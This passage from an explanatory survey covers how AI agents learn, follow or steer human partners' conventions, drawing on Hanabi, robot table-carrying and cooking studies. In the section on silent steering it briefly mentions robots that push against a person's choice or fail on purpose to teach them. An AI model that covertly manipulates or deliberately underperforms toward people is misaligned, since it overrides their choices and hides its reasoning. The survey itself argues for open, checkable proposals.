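The penalty measures how far the task module's probabilities are from the agent's average behaviour across its *n* training partners. If half the partners prefer option 2 and half prefer option 4, the average is 0.5 for each. If the task module gave option 2 a probability of 0.9 and option 4 a probability of 0.1, the penalty would be 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

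Shih and colleagues tested the agent on games like this one, on the block-placing game with Bob's misplaced red block, and on a small, one-colour version of Hanabi. With the penalty, the agent generally adapted to new partners better than the alternatives, which included a single network for all partners and separate modules without the penalty. The partners were programs, which in one test were based on choices people had made in an experiment, but nobody played with the agent live.

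The design can also carry a partner's conventions to a new task. Shih and colleagues changed only some situations in a game, froze the partner modules, and retrained the task module with half of the old partners. The agent then played the new task with the other half without further practice, and did better than the version without the penalty.

People also carry conventions over to new tasks. In the same study, 23 pairs of people played the option-choosing game in separate rooms and saw each other's choices only after each try. After five tries at three sets of options, they moved to three new sets. On the first try, pairs coordinated much better on the new set that had the same two good options as before than on a set with two different good options. So an AI partner that forgets a person's conventions when the task changes would lose something that people expect to keep.

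This agent takes much longer than one game to learn a new partner's convention. It retrains both modules by trial and error, and in the block-placing game each batch of training data contained 160 steps, or more than 25 six-turn games. It also has to be told which partner it is playing with.

In their theory, Shih and colleagues also assume that what a partner does in one situation reveals nothing about what they will do in another. This fits a preference for option 2 or 4, but not Bob's signal, which follows the same rule every time. A person who has learned what the red block means in one position might guess what it means in the others. An agent that treated each position separately would have to learn the signal once for every position.

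### What people think of these partners

Siu and colleagues (2021) compared Other-Play with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. Twenty-nine adults each played three games of two-player Hanabi with each agent. They didn't know which agent they were playing with, and the researchers balanced the order of the agents across the group. Players answered questions after every game and compared the two agents at the end.

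Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play didn't differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot on all seven comparisons of favourable qualities, including which agent they trusted more, which they understood better and which understood them better. Only the comparison of mental workload had no clear winner. Some players apparently found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

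All three people who scored 24 in at least one game with Other-Play stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had totalled 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, which suggests that people wanted something from a partner besides points.

The 19 players who rated themselves as more experienced judged Other-Play much more harshly than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with a partner whose moves they can't interpret. This fits the idea that people are most annoyed by a partner who breaks conventions when they already have conventions of their own.

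*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* followed up with a study of 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, then rated each agent on qualities including teamwork, trust and predictability. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings this time, which is consistent with the novices' ratings in the earlier experiment if the larger group included fewer experts.

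The researchers then checked which features of an agent's play with other AIs predicted its ratings from people. Leaving out an agent that moved at random, the correlations were all fairly weak:

| What the researchers measured | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| Score with separately trained copies | 0.23 |
| Score with the people who rated it | 0.20 |
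| Score in self-play | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.05, not significant |
| Discarding a card it knew was playable | −0.20 |

An agent's score with other versions of itself predicted people's ratings of it slightly better than its score with those same people did. The preference for agents that vary their actions may be specific to Hanabi, where an agent that only discarded would be a terrible partner. On an assembly line, people might prefer an agent that always does the same thing.

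Obvious blunders seem to matter a great deal. The researchers estimate that discarding known playable cards 1 percentage point more often is associated with a drop of 9 points on a 35-point teamwork scale. But no agent except the random one did this in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the estimate extends well beyond the data. Players could also press a button when a move looked questionable, which provides more direct evidence. Of the presses that followed a card the AI had played, 43% were for cards it already had enough information to identify as unplayable.

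The off-belief agents' ratings show that people can like a partner that doesn't learn their inventions, if its moves make sense at face value. However, people played only three or four games with each agent in these experiments, and a single short game in Zhang and colleagues' study. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played Hanabi with a person and two artificial agents, but only for two games each. So few games leave little time for a convention to form, or for a player to get annoyed that the AI keeps missing it.

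### Language models playing Hanabi

Language models learn about Hanabi from human writing before they play it, so they may start with conventions that people know. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 of them in teams of two to five. Models that reason before answering generally scored above 13, and those that don't scored below 10. The best models averaged about 15 to 18, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well play better.

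Different models played together fairly smoothly. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. By contrast, SAD's score fell from 24.0 with copies of itself to 3.0 with agents from other training runs.

This could mean that the models share conventions they picked up from people, but a simpler explanation is that they use few conventions that could clash. Off-belief agents scored 20.92 in the two-player game without using any conventions, so a team averaging 15 could still improve a lot through literal hints and careful counting alone. Ramesh and colleagues tested only one pair of models this way, and no human partners.

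The models also had little chance to learn a partner's habits. In two of the three set-ups, a model was given the current cards and what players knew about them, but no record of who had done what, so it had no way to detect that a partner always hinted "red" before a certain kind of move. In the third, the model received notes from its previous turn, including its guesses about what the other players knew and its reason for its last move.

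The models scored lower when they had to keep these notes than when the game software tracked what each player could deduce. o3 lost about 1.2 points on average, Grok 3 Mini 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 each. So even remembering the literal facts was hard for some of them. The same kind of notes could record what a partner's odd hints had turned out to mean, which would let a model learn a new convention within a game without changing its weights. But Ramesh and colleagues asked the models for deductions about the cards, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would use notes this way.

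## When should an agent follow its partner's convention, and when should it steer?

An agent that has recognised its partner's convention still has to decide whether to use it. In the 6-and-10 game, both players would gain from switching to the standard convention, but if the AI switches first, they earn nothing until the person does too, which may never happen.

### How many rounds steering needs

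Call the value of the person's convention *v* and the standard's advantage over it *d*, so that v = 6 and d = 4 in this game. With *n* rounds left, following earns nv. Suppose steering costs *k* rounds at zero points, after which the person switches with probability *p*. If they don't, the AI goes back to their convention. Steering then earns an average of

(n − k)(v + pd),

which is more than nv only if

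n > k(1 + v/(pd)).

If k = 3 and p = 0.5, steering raises the pair's expected score when more than 12 rounds are left. The pair loses 18 points over the three lost rounds and gains an average of 2 points in each later round, so it needs nine later rounds to make up the loss. If p = 0.2, the average gain is only 0.8 points a round and the threshold rises to 25.5 rounds. If the conventions are equally good, *d* is 0 and steering never makes up the loss, so the AI should follow.

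The formula assumes that a mismatch loses the pair only that round's points, that the AI knows by the end of the lost rounds whether the person will switch, and that the person doesn't mind being steered. It also treats both values as constant. Pairs in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's study needed far fewer words after a few rounds, so a convention the person has just invented may be worth more after some practice. A standard convention that the person has to learn may also be worth less at first.

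The AI may also be wrong about which convention is better. Suppose it thinks the standard probably earns 4 points more than the person's convention but might earn 4 points less, and that the pair wouldn't find out which. The expected advantage then takes the place of *d*:

| AI's confidence that the standard is better | Expected advantage | Rounds needed if p = 0.5 | Rounds needed if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
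| 100% | 4 | 12 | 25.5 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 14.3 | 31.1 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 18 | 40.5 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 48 | 115.5 |
| 50% | 0 | never | never |

Steering on a confident but mistaken judgement loses more points than steering on a correct one gains. With 30 rounds left and p = 0.5, following earns 180 points. If the AI steers and is right, the pair earns 216 on average, a gain of 36. If it steers towards a convention that is actually worth 2 points, they earn 108 on average, a loss of 72. The AI gives up three rounds in both cases. A pair that can see its score could switch back and lose less.

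### A model of whether people switch

The AI usually won't know *p* in advance. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a robot that estimates a person's willingness to switch while they work together. In the main example, a person and a robot called HERB have to turn a table before carrying it out of a room. Turning it one way leaves the robot facing the door, so its sensor can detect the exit. A person who doesn't know about the sensor may prefer the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

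The Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model describes how the person responds to the robot. At each step, if the person sees the robot doing the task a different way, they switch to that way with probability α, their adaptability, and otherwise continue with their own. The memory is bounded because people in the model judge what the robot is doing from only the last few steps.

The robot starts by treating five possible values of α as equally likely. Each time the person sees the robot's way and refuses it, the robot uses Bayes' rule to shift its belief towards the lower values. The last column of this table applies the threshold to the 6-and-10 game, assuming that one more attempt takes one round.

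| Refusals so far | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α | Rounds needed for one more attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 | 4 |
| One | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 | 7 |
| Two | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 | 10 |
| Three | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 0.12 | 14 |

An AI with 10 rounds left should try to steer its partner once, and try again if the person refuses. If the second attempt also fails, the AI should give up, because a third attempt is justified only with more than 10 rounds left, and by then only 8 remain.

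HERB's planning is more general than this rule. The robot observes the table and everyone's recent moves but not α, which makes this a mixed-observability Markov decision process. An algorithm computes in advance the move with the highest expected total reward for each combination of table position, recent moves and belief about α. During the task, the robot updates its belief and looks up the next move. The same plan makes it insist with people who seem willing to switch and give way to people who don't.

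The plan also accounts for what the robot will learn from each move. Nikolaidis and colleagues note that in a task with several stages, the robot might disagree with a person who is already doing the right thing, if disagreeing at that stage does little harm to the task and helps the robot learn how adaptable the person is.

In a pilot study with 30 people, the model assumed that people remembered only one step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept swapping sides. The robot would switch to the person's original way just before the person went back to it, then conclude that the person was following its lead. Assuming a memory of three steps largely avoids this mistake, but assuming a much longer one would make the robot slow to detect real changes.

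### Performance and trust with three kinds of robot

In the main table-carrying experiment, 69 people worked online with a simulated HERB, choosing moves with buttons and watching videos of the result. Some worked with the adaptive robot, some with a fixed robot that always turned the table its own way, and others with a robot that had learned their preference by swapping roles with them, a method called cross-training.

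With the adaptive robot, 57% of people ended up turning the table the robot's way, compared with 26% after cross-training. Everyone did with the fixed robot, because they couldn't finish the task otherwise. People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one, and no less trustworthy than the cross-trained one. Their satisfaction with the adaptive and fixed robots didn't differ significantly.

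These people probably didn't have very strong preferences. The researchers had encouraged them to prefer the worse way by telling them the table was already turned slightly in that direction, and had left out anyone who preferred the robot's way from the start.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar comparison with a real robot arm. Fifty-one people used a joystick to direct the arm as it cleared two bottles from a table. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then designated the other bottle the better choice.

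| Robot | Took the better bottle at least once in three trials | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: always went for the better bottle | everyone | significantly lower than with mutual adaptation |
| Mutual adaptation: guided people who seemed willing | 12 of 16 people | 3.94 out of 5 |
| One-way adaptation: followed the person | 2 of 17 people | highest, but not significantly different from mutual adaptation |

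Mutual adaptation therefore achieved much of the fixed robot's performance with little apparent loss of trust. But with so few people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of trust compared with simply following. The researchers also told people in the two adaptive groups that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow them, but didn't report giving the fixed-robot group this warning, so some of that group's distrust may have been surprise.

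Only the robot could move the arm, so disagreement didn't hold up the task as it did with the table. A robot rewarded only for performance would have ignored the joystick. The researchers therefore gave the robot 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and took away up to 0.32 points for every step in which it seemed to be going against the person. About three steps of open disagreement cancel the better bottle's one-point advantage. Setting this penalty means deciding how much the person's wishes should count, and the experiment can't determine the right number.

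### Giving way can make later steering harder

Following a partner first to earn trust may not make the partner easier to steer later. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa tested a version of this strategy with 43 people who carried the table four times. After the first two trials, the robot reset its belief about each person and tried again to guide them. People who had got their own way the first time now trusted the robot more, but they had also become more confident in their own ability to do the task, and only 13% of them switched.

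At the start, the people most likely to switch were those who trusted the robot more and were less sure of themselves. So following may have raised both people's trust, which should help with steering, and their confidence, which should hinder it.

Another 58 people carried the table and then met the robot in a narrow hallway, where the two had to pass on opposite sides. Of the people who had refused to adapt with the table, 79% refused to adapt in the hallway, compared with half of those who had adapted with the table. Several people said they had learned to expect the robot to give way. One wrote, "I stood my ground," and said they knew from the table that HERB would "eventually figure it out". The result could also be explained by some people being more stubborn than others.

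The formula for the threshold treats *p* as fixed for each person, but these comments suggest that *p* depends partly on how the AI has behaved before. If an AI is going to propose a different convention, it should probably do so early, when more rounds remain and the person hasn't yet learned that they can get their way by waiting. However, that is also when the AI knows least about the person's convention.

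### Training agents to probe

HERB had to choose between two ways of doing a task, both of which its partner could do. A partner may know several conventions but not all of them. Sriraman and colleagues trained an agent for this situation. The October 2026 version of *ConventionPlay* has three levels:

- Level 0 partners each keep to one convention, which they learned in self-play.
- Level 1 partners can each follow at least two conventions, but never all of them. They learn this by training with level 0 partners.
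- The level 2 agent, which is the one meant for use, trains with both kinds of partner.

Nobody tells the level 2 agent which kind of partner it has. A partner that keeps using a poor convention may know no other, or it may be ready to switch if the agent tries a better one. The agent has to try a better one to find out. Fictitious Co-Play and similar methods train an agent only with partners that never switch, so it has no reason to learn to test whether a partner will switch.

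Sriraman and colleagues tested the agents in three games. In the first, players choose among eight actions for 20 rounds and score when they match. In the second, they meet at one of six landmarks, and in the third, they build an object by one of five methods. When its partner was stuck on the worst action in the matching game, the ConventionPlay agent probed for 3 to 6 rounds before adopting that action, while most other agents settled on it within 1 to 3 rounds.

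When the conventions differ in value, Sriraman and colleagues put the agent's gains at 10–50% with adaptable partners and its losses at 0–5% with fixed ones. These are its scores out of 100 when every convention had a different value, using the better of its two ways of grouping conventions, next to the best score by any rival:

| Game | Fixed partners: best rival | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: best rival | Adaptable partners: ConventionPlay |
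|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Building an object | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The agent spends 3 to 6 of 20 rounds on probing, but it probes most when its partner's convention is worth least, so it gives up few points in each lost round. The threshold also depends on what the convention is worth. If the person's convention is worth 1 point and the standard 10, losing three rounds to probing is worthwhile with only five rounds left, even if *p* is 0.2.

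The very low scores in the building game have a different cause. Most rivals had learned to wait for their partner to choose a method, so when the partner was waiting too, neither started. The same thing happened when all five methods were equally good. In that case, ConventionPlay scored 83 with adaptable partners, while several rivals scored below 10. So the advice to follow when conventions are equally good applies only if the partner has already chosen one, because otherwise one of them has to choose first.

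All the partners in these tests were programs. Some switched the first time the agent used a convention they knew, whereas about four in ten of HERB's human partners never switched. Programs also can't get annoyed, so the small losses with fixed partners don't reflect a person's irritation at an agent that ignores what they are doing for several rounds.

### Leading people in a kitchen

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, trained an agent in a similar way and tested it with people. In their version of Overcooked, a team can make any of three salads, each player has to supply one of the two ingredients, and the players can't talk. The level 0 partners always make the same salad, and the level 1 partners learned to wait and see which salad the other player was making. The NestRL agent trained with these level 1 partners and learned to go first. It committed to a salad before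 its partner in 80% of episodes, and the partner followed its choice in 84% of those.

When partners could make only some of the salads, the agent also learned to probe by picking up one ingredient and holding it. Partners who could use the ingredient fetched the matching one after about 12 steps, while other partners took about 29. If the ingredient didn't suit the partner, the agent changed salads 61% of the time. It then succeeded in 21% of episodes, compared with none when it stuck to its choice, so recovering from a wrong guess was hard even for an agent trained to do it.

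NestRL succeeded in 82% of episodes with adaptive partners it had not encountered in training. Five other designs succeeded in 35–56% after training only with fixed partners and in 68–92% after nested training. Adaptive training partners therefore seem to matter more than the agent's network design.

Twenty-five people then played ten episodes with NestRL and ten with PACE, the strongest of the other agents. Teams with NestRL delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for PACE, and people rated NestRL significantly more adaptive. Its success rate also rose over each round of five episodes, while PACE's stayed flat. Biswas and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent adapts to people. But the agent usually led in the simulations, so people may also have been learning to follow it.

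This is good evidence that an agent can help by going first, but it doesn't test whether an agent can move people from a worse convention to a better one, because any of the three salads counted as a success.

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, do reward an agent for moving its team towards better ways of playing. Their method first trains a pool of teams and gives each a quality score from 0 to 1. A separate network then watches the current game and estimates how much it resembles each team in the pool. The resemblance-weighted average of the scores is a running estimate of how well the team is playing:

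Q = Σₘ p(m) × S(m),

where p(m) is the resemblance to team *m* and S(m) is that team's score. During training, the agent earns a bonus whenever Q rises over the next few steps.

Suppose the pool has three teams, with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. If the current game resembles them by 60%, 30% and 10%, Q is 0.37. If the agent's moves shift the resemblance to 20%, 30% and 50%, Q rises to 0.69 and the agent earns a bonus proportional to the 0.32 increase. The agent receives no penalty when Q falls, which keeps training stable but could in principle reward an agent for letting the team get worse and then improving it again.

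HERB estimates how likely the person is to switch, and the ConventionPlay agent learns to find this out by probing. Sheng and Paleja's agent doesn't estimate this separately. It learns which moves tend to improve a team's play, and it can help without anyone deciding to change conventions.

Thirty people tested this agent, ten alone with it and twenty in pairs with it as a third player. Each person or pair played in three kitchens, and the agent significantly outscored both rivals in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. With two people in a kitchen that forced them to cooperate, it scored 479 points, while the rivals scored 435 and 423. With one person in a kitchen that required a long chain of steps, it scored 251, while the rivals scored 217 and 174. Each comparison had ten teams, so the study could have missed smaller gains elsewhere. People still trusted the machine players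 less than their human teammates.

These agents all learned to choose among conventions that appeared in training. If a person invents a new one, the agent has no estimate of how well it works and might steer the person away from it just because it resembles a weak strategy.

### Language models prefer to give directions

Language models can lead by telling a partner what to do. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model and a person each controlled a character in a small maze, and the pair won when either character reached the exit. Only one character could move per turn. The model could move its own character or give the turn to the person, with or without recommending a direction.

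In all 480 games, the model's first decision was either to move itself or to recommend a direction to the person. Later in the games, models almost never handed over a move without a recommendation. GPT 5.6 Sol, Command A+ and Qwen 3.8 27B gave the person the first turn in 78–83% of games where the person's route was shorter, and took it themselves in at least 95% of the others. Command R, an older model that could solve only 22% of the mazes alone, didn't choose according to whose route was shorter.

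The models could see the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their character, so a recommendation was usually helpful and doesn't mean that the models were too directive. Each maze also had only one route from any point to the exit, so there were never two equally good ways to proceed. A fairer test of whether models can let someone else lead would give the person information that the model lacks.

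The four human players also co-wrote the paper, so they knew what the study was about and may have responded to the recommendations differently from other people. Li and colleagues say their results apply only to these models and this setting.

### Silent steering and open proposals

People may object that a partner who steers overrides their choice. The person invented the convention and may have reasons that don't appear in the score. A cook might put onions on the counter because of a sore wrist. In the 6-and-10 game, silent steering works by making the person's choice worthless until they give it up. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a planning method in which a robot may even fail on purpose to teach the person what works.

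The trust ratings don't settle this objection. They measure whether people are comfortable with the robot, and someone can be comfortable with a partner that has steered them without their noticing.

But a partner that always follows may leave the person worse off than they would choose. Nikolaidis and colleagues argue that robots increasingly have information that people lack, and HERB's view of the door is a simple example. Someone who turns the table the wrong way because they don't know about the sensor hasn't really chosen between the two options. This is a good reason to tell them about the sensor, but a weaker one to push against them until they give in.

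Telling people can also work better. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) repeated the table-carrying task online with 151 people and let some of the robots speak. One robot could say "Let's rotate the table clockwise", and another could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task". Both could still disagree silently, and the planner determined when they spoke.

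| Robot | People who switched | Trust compared with the silent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 60% | – |
| Could ask for a particular move | 100% | equivalent |
| Could say that it knew best | 79%, not significantly more | not shown to be equivalent |

People who heard the robot say it knew best often didn't believe it. One commented that "he thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up, the robot said the same sentence without "I think". This time 90% switched, not significantly more than the earlier 79%, and people were no more inclined to trust the robot.

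A spoken request can change both *k* and *p*. If silent steering takes three rounds and persuades 60% of people, it is worthwhile in the 6-and-10 game when more than 10.5 rounds are left. If a request takes one round and persuades everyone, it is worthwhile when more than 2.5 are left. People who care about their own way of doing things will refuse more often than in these examples, and the people in the experiment had little reason to care.

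But a more persuasive AI does more damage when it is wrong. If everyone complies and the AI has recommended a convention worth 2 points, a pair with 30 rounds left earns 58 points instead of 180. The person is then the only check on the AI's judgement, and neither "let's rotate the table clockwise" nor a claim to know best helps them assess it. None of the robots gave a reason that the person could verify, such as "I can see the door from that side". Nikolaidis and colleagues cite research on driving in which messages like "There is an obstacle ahead", which a driver can check by looking, improved performance, while messages that only described what the car was doing made it worse.

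If enough rounds are left, an AI that can talk should therefore propose the other convention, say why it might be better, and ask whether there is a reason for the current one. The answer may show that the AI was wrong about *d*. If the person rejects the proposal, the AI has learned more than it would from several rounds of silent disagreement, and should follow the current convention unless it causes problems for people outside the pair.

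Silent steering is easier to defend when the partners can't talk, losing a few rounds does little harm, and the person can easily refuse. In Overcooked, an agent that can't talk can still propose an ingredient by holding up a tomato and waiting a moment. If the person reaches for a potato instead, the agent should treat that as a refusal and put the tomato down.

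## When do other people's needs favour a standard convention?

A convention can suit two partners and still cause trouble for someone who joins them, takes over from one of them or checks their work. Suppose a nurse and an AI track the equipment on a ward and have started calling one unreliable infusion pump "Gerald". The name works well for them, but a colleague who takes over from the nurse and reads that Gerald needs a new battery may not know what "Gerald" refers to.

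Psychologists have measured how well outsiders can follow a pair's conversation. In a classic experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark (1989), some people matched pictures while talking to the person describing them, and others did so while only listening. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. People who could talk matched the pictures almost perfectly. Overhearers got about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Those who started listening only in the third round got 68–73%, even though they could pause the recording.

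An overhearer can't ask questions, and the director moves on as soon as the matcher has understood. That alone seems to account for about one error in ten by the fourth round. Late overhearers, who had also missed the long descriptions that explained the short names, got about three in ten wrong.

Hawkins and colleagues describe the shortened messages as often incomprehensible to people who missed the start. But the late overhearers got about seven in ten right, so many of the names must have kept some of their ordinary meaning. A stranger can tell what to look for from "the ice skater" but not from "Gerald".

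### Taking over from a partner

*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) tested four versions of a tangram game, with eight groups of students in each. The versions differed in what the newcomer did during the six rounds before taking over. The last column below compares the six rounds the newcomer then played with six rounds at the speed the old pair had reached.

| What the newcomer did beforehand | Old pair's last round | Newcomer's first round | Extra time over six rounds |
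|---|---|---|---|
| Sat silently beside the director | 44 seconds | 70 seconds | 1 second |
| Watched and listened from another room | 55 seconds | 128 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Heard everything but couldn't see the figures | 50 seconds | 217 seconds | 258 seconds |
| Did something unrelated | 48 seconds | 196 seconds | 242 seconds |

Hearing the names without seeing the figures didn't help newcomers. Directors used about 46 words per figure with them in the first round, compared with 30 for newcomers who had heard nothing. A colleague who inherits a chat log full of private names, with no record of what they refer to, may be in a similar position.

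Directors knew that the newcomers who had sat beside them and those who had watched from another room had seen and heard the same things. Yet directors used phrases that treated a figure as already familiar, such as "the stair climber", for 86% of figures with the first kind of newcomer and only 50% with the second. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark conclude that speakers are more confident about what they share with someone who was part of the conversation. The newcomers who watched from another room came from a different university, but their groups had been about as fast as the others in the first six rounds. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) cites a similar finding from a study of group conversations, where accepted but silent participants understood nearly as much as the people being spoken to, and overhearers understood less.

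Sitting in is a slow way to prepare for a handover, though. The silent newcomers spent nearly 16 minutes beside the director and saved about 4 minutes afterwards. Sitting in makes sense if the person has to be there anyway, or if mistakes after the handover would be serious.

A glossary might take less effort. Once a newcomer had identified a figure, the director could have said "let's call this one the stair climber from now on", but Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark found that no director did this. After the first round, directors took about as long to shorten their descriptions with a completely new partner as they had with the old one. An AI could easily offer its list of names at a handover, but this experiment doesn't show how much time that would save.

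Steering is also more worthwhile when the person's convention harms outsiders. In the 6-and-10 game, with three lost rounds and an even chance that the person switches, steering was justified only if more than 12 rounds remained. If each round of the person's convention also loses a colleague 2 points, steering is justified if more than 7 rounds remain.

### When the outsider is an AI

The colleague who takes over or checks the work may itself be an AI. Wang and colleagues tested such a case using recordings from 2001 of ten pairs of students matching pictures of baskets and dogs. Each pair played four rounds with each kind of picture and made no mistakes. Seven vision-language models, which process text and images, then read the transcripts and tried to pick the ten pictures one student had described to the other, in order, from a set of thirteen.

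GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, averaging between 46% and 77% depending on the round and where they started. The models with downloadable weights never averaged above 43%. Picking at random would give about 8%.

Schober and Clark's overhearers improved as they listened, but the models didn't improve consistently. Giving GPT-4o the correct answers after each round made no significant difference. Giving it all four transcripts at once lowered its score, by 26 percentage points for the baskets in the last round. Giving it the first-round descriptions one at a time raised its score by 16 points on the dogs but not significantly on the baskets, so some of its trouble came from keeping track of a long conversation.

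Wang and colleagues had no human overhearers for these recordings, so the exact gap between the models and people is unknown. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do much better. But the results are a reason to check that an AI can follow a pair's shorthand before relying on it to take over. If it can't, a short list of names and the items they refer to may help it more than a full transcript.

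### Radio phrases and medication orders

Some professions avoid the problem by telling their members which words to use. Annex 10 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation requires pilots and controllers to use standard phrases, and allows plain language only when no standard phrase will do. The US Federal Aviation Administration's Aeronautical Information Manual tells pilots to keep jargon and chatter off the radio.

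Pilots on the same frequency can hear one another and use what they hear to work out where other aircraft are. In 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off in fog at Tenerife while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway. The KLM co-pilot radioed something like "we are now at take-off", which the controller took to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting. The message worried the Pan Am crew, who radioed that they were still taxiing, but the controller spoke at the same time and the two transmissions interfered with each other. The collision killed 583 people. Under today's international rules, pilots and controllers say "take-off" only when a controller gives or cancels permission to take off, and otherwise use words such as "departure".

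An ambiguous phrase contributed to the Tenerife disaster, but so did fog and blocked transmissions, and the KLM captain had started the take-off without permission. We can't tell from one accident how many others standard phrases prevent.

In medicine, the restrictions apply mostly to writing. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, introduced a "Do Not Use" list in 2004. It includes these items:

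| Don't write | What can go wrong | Write instead |
|---|---|---|
| U | The reader sees a 0 or a 4 | unit |
| QD (every day) | The reader sees QOD (every other day) | daily |
| 1.0 mg | The reader misses the point and sees 10 mg | 1 mg |
| MS | It can mean morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate | the drug's full name |

The list bans the extra zero in medication orders but allows it in laboratory results, where it shows how precise a measurement is. So even here, whether a notation is acceptable depends on what the reader will use it for.

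Brunetti, Santell and Hicks (2007), in *The Impact of Abbreviations on Patient Safety*, examined 643,151 medication errors that 682 healthcare facilities reported between 2004 and 2006. The facilities attributed 29,974 of them (4.7%) to abbreviations, and "QD" alone accounted for 43% of these. This is good evidence that abbreviations cause errors in practice. But nobody counted how often staff read the same abbreviations correctly, so we can't tell from the figures how likely an abbreviation is to cause an error. The figures also include errors that staff caught before a patient received the drug.

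All of these abbreviations were shared conventions. Doctors had used "QD" as a standard abbreviation for generations, and hospitals replaced it because a different standard was safer. An AI that steers a person towards standard terms therefore needs to know which standard is current. A code that only two people know would presumably confuse other readers more often.

The case for strict rules is much weaker when mistakes do little harm. If a piece of shorthand saves 2 seconds per use and a misreading wastes an hour, the shorthand saves time overall only if readers misread it less than once in 1,800 uses. If a misreading means picking up the wrong basket and losing 10 seconds, the shorthand saves time as long as readers misread it less than once in five uses. Pilots and nurses also often have to act quickly on a message from someone they can't easily question, whereas two people sorting baskets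 can just ask.

### Mixed groups of people and AI agents

An AI's choice of words can also affect which conventions a group adopts, because habits from one partnership can spread as people change partners. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied this in groups of 24 made up of people and copies of a Qwen language model that can process images.

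Every group described the same tangram throughout. In each of 40 rounds, the members worked in new random pairs, and each partner separately wrote one sentence describing the tangram. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The people, who earned more money for higher scores, were students at Chinese universities, writing in English. They knew that any partner might be an AI.

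Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the average similarity between members' descriptions in the last round, corrected for individual style. Identical sentences would have a similarity of 1.

| AI agents | People | Agreement | Compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 | 8.0% higher |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 | 23.1% lower |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 | 14.5% lower |
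| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | 4% higher |

In groups with three agents, the agents seemed to move further towards the people's way of describing the figure than the people did towards theirs, but with so few agents the difference was not statistically significant. With eight or more, the people moved significantly further. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people to agree, a moderate number pull the group towards competing conventions, and a large majority lead the group to agree on the agents' convention.

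The groups of 3 and 18 agents agreed about equally well but settled on very different descriptions. With three agents, the common words included "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, they included "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". Another language model rated each description from 0 to 1 for how far it compared the figure to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18. By contrast, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's directors moved from geometric parts towards resemblances as they gained practice.

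The agents had an advantage because their descriptions all came from the same model and so were alike from the start. They also changed their descriptions less than people did during the game. Their partners therefore kept getting similar wording from different agents, much as if many people in the group had already agreed on it.

#### What happened when agents followed or persisted

Chen and colleagues ran two further groups with eight agents and 16 people. They told the agents in one group to imitate their partners' phrasing, and those in the other to keep their own descriptions stable. They then calculated the ratio of the agents' influence on the group's ideas, such as seeing the figure as an animal or as a set of shapes, to their influence on its vocabulary. A ratio below 1 means the agents influenced the vocabulary more than the ideas.

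| Instruction to the agents | Agreement | Influence on ideas ÷ influence on vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Imitate the partner | no significant change | 0.34 |
| Keep own description | 9.6% lower | 1.30 |

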